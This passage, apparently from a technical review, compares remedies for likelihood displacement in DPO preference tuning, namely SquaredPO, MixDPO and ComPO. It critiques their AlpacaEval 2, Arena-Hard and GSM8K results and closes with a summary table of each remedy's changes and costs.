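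When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, chosen answers lost probability, but much less than under DPO. Of the answers whose probability fell in the first epoch, only 4.2% kept losing probability in every later epoch, compared with nearly all under DPO.

The paper's explanation is that dividing by $t_w$ strengthens the upward push on a chosen answer as it becomes less likely. But the loss also divides by $t_l$, which strongly affects the margin. With $\beta$ at 0.01 and the chosen answer unchanged, DPO reaches a margin of 1 only when the rejected answer has lost 100 units of log-probability, while SquaredPO reaches it after a loss of 3.4 units. SquaredPO's pushes can therefore fade after a small change in the model, so it may limit displacement mainly by limiting how far the model moves.

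The win rates fit this interpretation. SquaredPO's win rate against the starting model stayed near 51%, so it avoided DPO's decline but barely improved. Comparing it with a DPO model stopped at the same KL divergence would show whether the new loss has any benefit beyond that of early stopping.

After one epoch, SquaredPO scored 29.2% on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat benchmark, about level with DPO's 29.6%. It adds no new setting to tune, and the researchers used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO. They tested quality on only one model trained on one dataset, updated only small matrices added to the model, and ran no dedicated maths test.

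### Using supervised training on difficult pairs

The remaining remedies assume that some pairs are unsuitable for a margin loss. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if its two answers have similar quality ratings. Their method, MixDPO, trains on the easy pairs with DPO and then uses only the chosen answers from the difficult ones:

$$\mathcal{L} = -(1-z)\,\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big) \;-\; z\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

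Here $z$ is 1 if the ratings differ by less than a threshold and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at 0.5, 7,387 of UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 pairs count as difficult. Training also uses the easy pairs in order, from the largest rating gap to the smallest.

The earlier chat comparison of DPO and DPOP on Llama-3-8B comes from this paper, which tested several other remedies in the same way. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge:

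| Method | Win rate, adjusted for length | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO+NLL | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| Cal-DPO | 4.6% | 7.5% |
| DPO on half the pairs, filtered by CHES score | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| DPO on 90% of the pairs, filtered by CHES score | 8.1% | 13.9% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

Every remedy except MixDPO did worse than plain DPO, and MixDPO's lead is fragile. Its adjusted win rate fell to 6.5% when the threshold was raised to 1, to 7.1% when difficulty was measured by a reward model, and to 8.8% when it was measured by the distance between the answers' embeddings, all below DPO's score. MixDPO also scored lower than DPO on Arena-Hard (16.6% against 20.4%), although it did slightly better on MT-Bench. Its lead on AlpacaEval 2 was smaller for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

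It's doubtful that MixDPO works by preventing displacement. Pang and colleagues measured win rates and benchmark scores but didn't check whether chosen answers stayed likely. They expected difficult pairs to contain similar answers, but the embeddings of the two answers tended to be further apart when the ratings were closer. The benefit may come from the order of the pairs, or from the final round of SFT, which they suggest counteracts DPO's tendency towards long answers.

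Unusually for this literature, they also tested mathematics:

| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | MixDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 47.5% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 30.5% | 35.5% | 38.5% |

On Mistral 7B, MixDPO preserved GSM8K accuracy, whereas DPO reduced it. However, every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 problems and a standard error of about 3.5 points. The comparison doesn't include DPOP, DPO+NLL or CHES filtering, so it can't show which remedy best preserves mathematical reasoning.

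These scores also bear on the conflicting results for Llama 3. Pang and colleagues used models released by Meng and colleagues as baselines. The SimPO version of Llama-3-Base scored 31.5% on GSM8K in Meng and colleagues' test, well below its starting model, but 51.5% in Pang and colleagues' test, slightly above the starting model. A sample of 200 problems can't explain a 20-point difference, so much of the original loss in that setting probably came from how the test program ran the model or extracted its answers. Mistral 7B trained with DPO showed a loss in both tests.

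### Learning from difficult pairs without gradients

ComPO, from *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, uses both answers in a difficult pair but avoids a margin loss. A pair counts as difficult if its answers' log-probabilities under the reference model differ by 3 or less. After ordinary DPO on the other pairs, ComPO handles each difficult pair, or small batch of them, as follows:

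1. It makes about 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's output layer, each starting from the current parameters.
2. It counts a change as a success if the chosen answer becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely.
3. It adds up the random directions, with successes pointing one way and failures the other, and discards the smallest entries of the result.
4. It moves the output layer a short distance in the direction of the successes, or skips the update if no more than 20% of the changes succeeded.

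The rule in step 4 makes ComPO partly a filter. For small random changes, the expected success rate is the angle between the two answers' gradients divided by 360 degrees. It is 25% if the gradients are unrelated and close to zero if they point the same way. A cut-off of 20% corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so ComPO tends to skip the pairs whose gradients are most similar. Three of the first ten difficult pairs the paper examines had average success counts below the cut-off, assuming 1,600 changes were tried, as for Mistral.

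The same experiments show what happens when one simply discards difficult pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, this time with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge:

| Model | DPO on all pairs | Difficult pairs discarded | Discarded, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
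| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Discarding the pairs made almost no difference. Adding ComPO improved every score, although it used only 100 of the difficult pairs. At least one gain is inflated, because the 26.2% for Mistral-7B-Instruct is the best of five runs. The average was 25.0%, which reduces the gain over discarding from 2.3 points to 1.1. On Arena-Hard, the same model's score fell from 14.2% to 10.5%.

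There is little evidence on how ComPO affects likelihood. In the clearest example, the chosen answer's log-probability rose from −46.761 to −46.728 and the rejected one's fell from −47.410 to −47.520. Both changes are in the right direction, but the increase of 0.033 is tiny compared with the falls that DPO can cause, and ComPO normally runs after DPO has changed the model.

The newest version also samples answers from the current model and takes smaller steps when they suggest it has drifted from the reference model. Combined with reusing earlier successful batches, this raised Qwen3-4B-Base's AlpacaEval 2 score from 16.2% to 18.6%. The paper leaves reasoning tasks to future work.

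ComPO's main drawback is computing time. For Mistral 7B, 600 random changes took about 50 seconds on 30 graphics processors, although each processor needed much less memory than DPO normally does. CHES filtering is also slow. In Pang and colleagues' tests, scoring UltraFeedback took 50 minutes, while training on it took 40.

### The remedies compared

The table includes remedies from earlier sections. A result for mathematics appears only where researchers tested it directly.

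| Remedy | What it changes | What researchers measured | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPOP | Penalises a fall in the chosen answer | Chosen answers stayed likely; mathematics rose in some tests and fell in others | Weaker chat in one comparison |
| SFT or NLL term | Pushes the chosen answer up directly | Often better mathematics than without the term; chosen answers more likely | Often weaker chat |
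| Lower learning rate | Moves the model less | SimPO lost 1.5 points on GSM8K instead of 21 | Smaller chat gains |
| DPO-Shift | Weakens the push against the rejected answer | Chosen answers more likely; mixed chat results | Smaller margin; another setting to tune |
| Reward calibration | Rebalances both pushes during training | Chosen answers usually preserved; better chat on one model; mathematics mostly unchanged | About 4–18% more training time |
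| DPO-PG | Removes the direct push against the rejected answer | Chosen answers more likely | Less pressure on rejected answers |
| Constant total probability | Penalises changes in the pair's combined probability | Chosen answers preserved; better chat and general benchmarks | Another setting to tune |
| SquaredPO | Replaces the KL divergence | Chosen answers fell less; no late decline in summaries; chat level with DPO | Little improvement over the starting model |
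| Logits-SAM | Computes gradients at shifted output-layer parameters | Chosen answers more likely; better chat | 2–3% more training time; sensitive to the size of the shift |
| CHES filtering | Discards pairs with similar hidden embeddings | Refusals preserved; weaker chat in one comparison | Scoring time; less training data |
| MixDPO | Uses SFT on difficult pairs | Better chat than DPO on two of three tests with Llama-3-8B; GSM8K preserved in a small test | Sensitive to how one defines difficulty |
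| ComPO | Replaces gradients with random trials on difficult pairs | Slightly better chat on most tests; tiny likelihood changes in the right direction | Many trials per update |
| Step-DPO and Full-Step-DPO | Compare or weight single steps | GSM8K accuracy rose slightly where DPO often lowered it | Needs a way to judge steps |
| NTHR | Softens penalties on some tokens in GRPO | Correct answers gained more probability; small gains in mathematics | Extra scoring of tokens |
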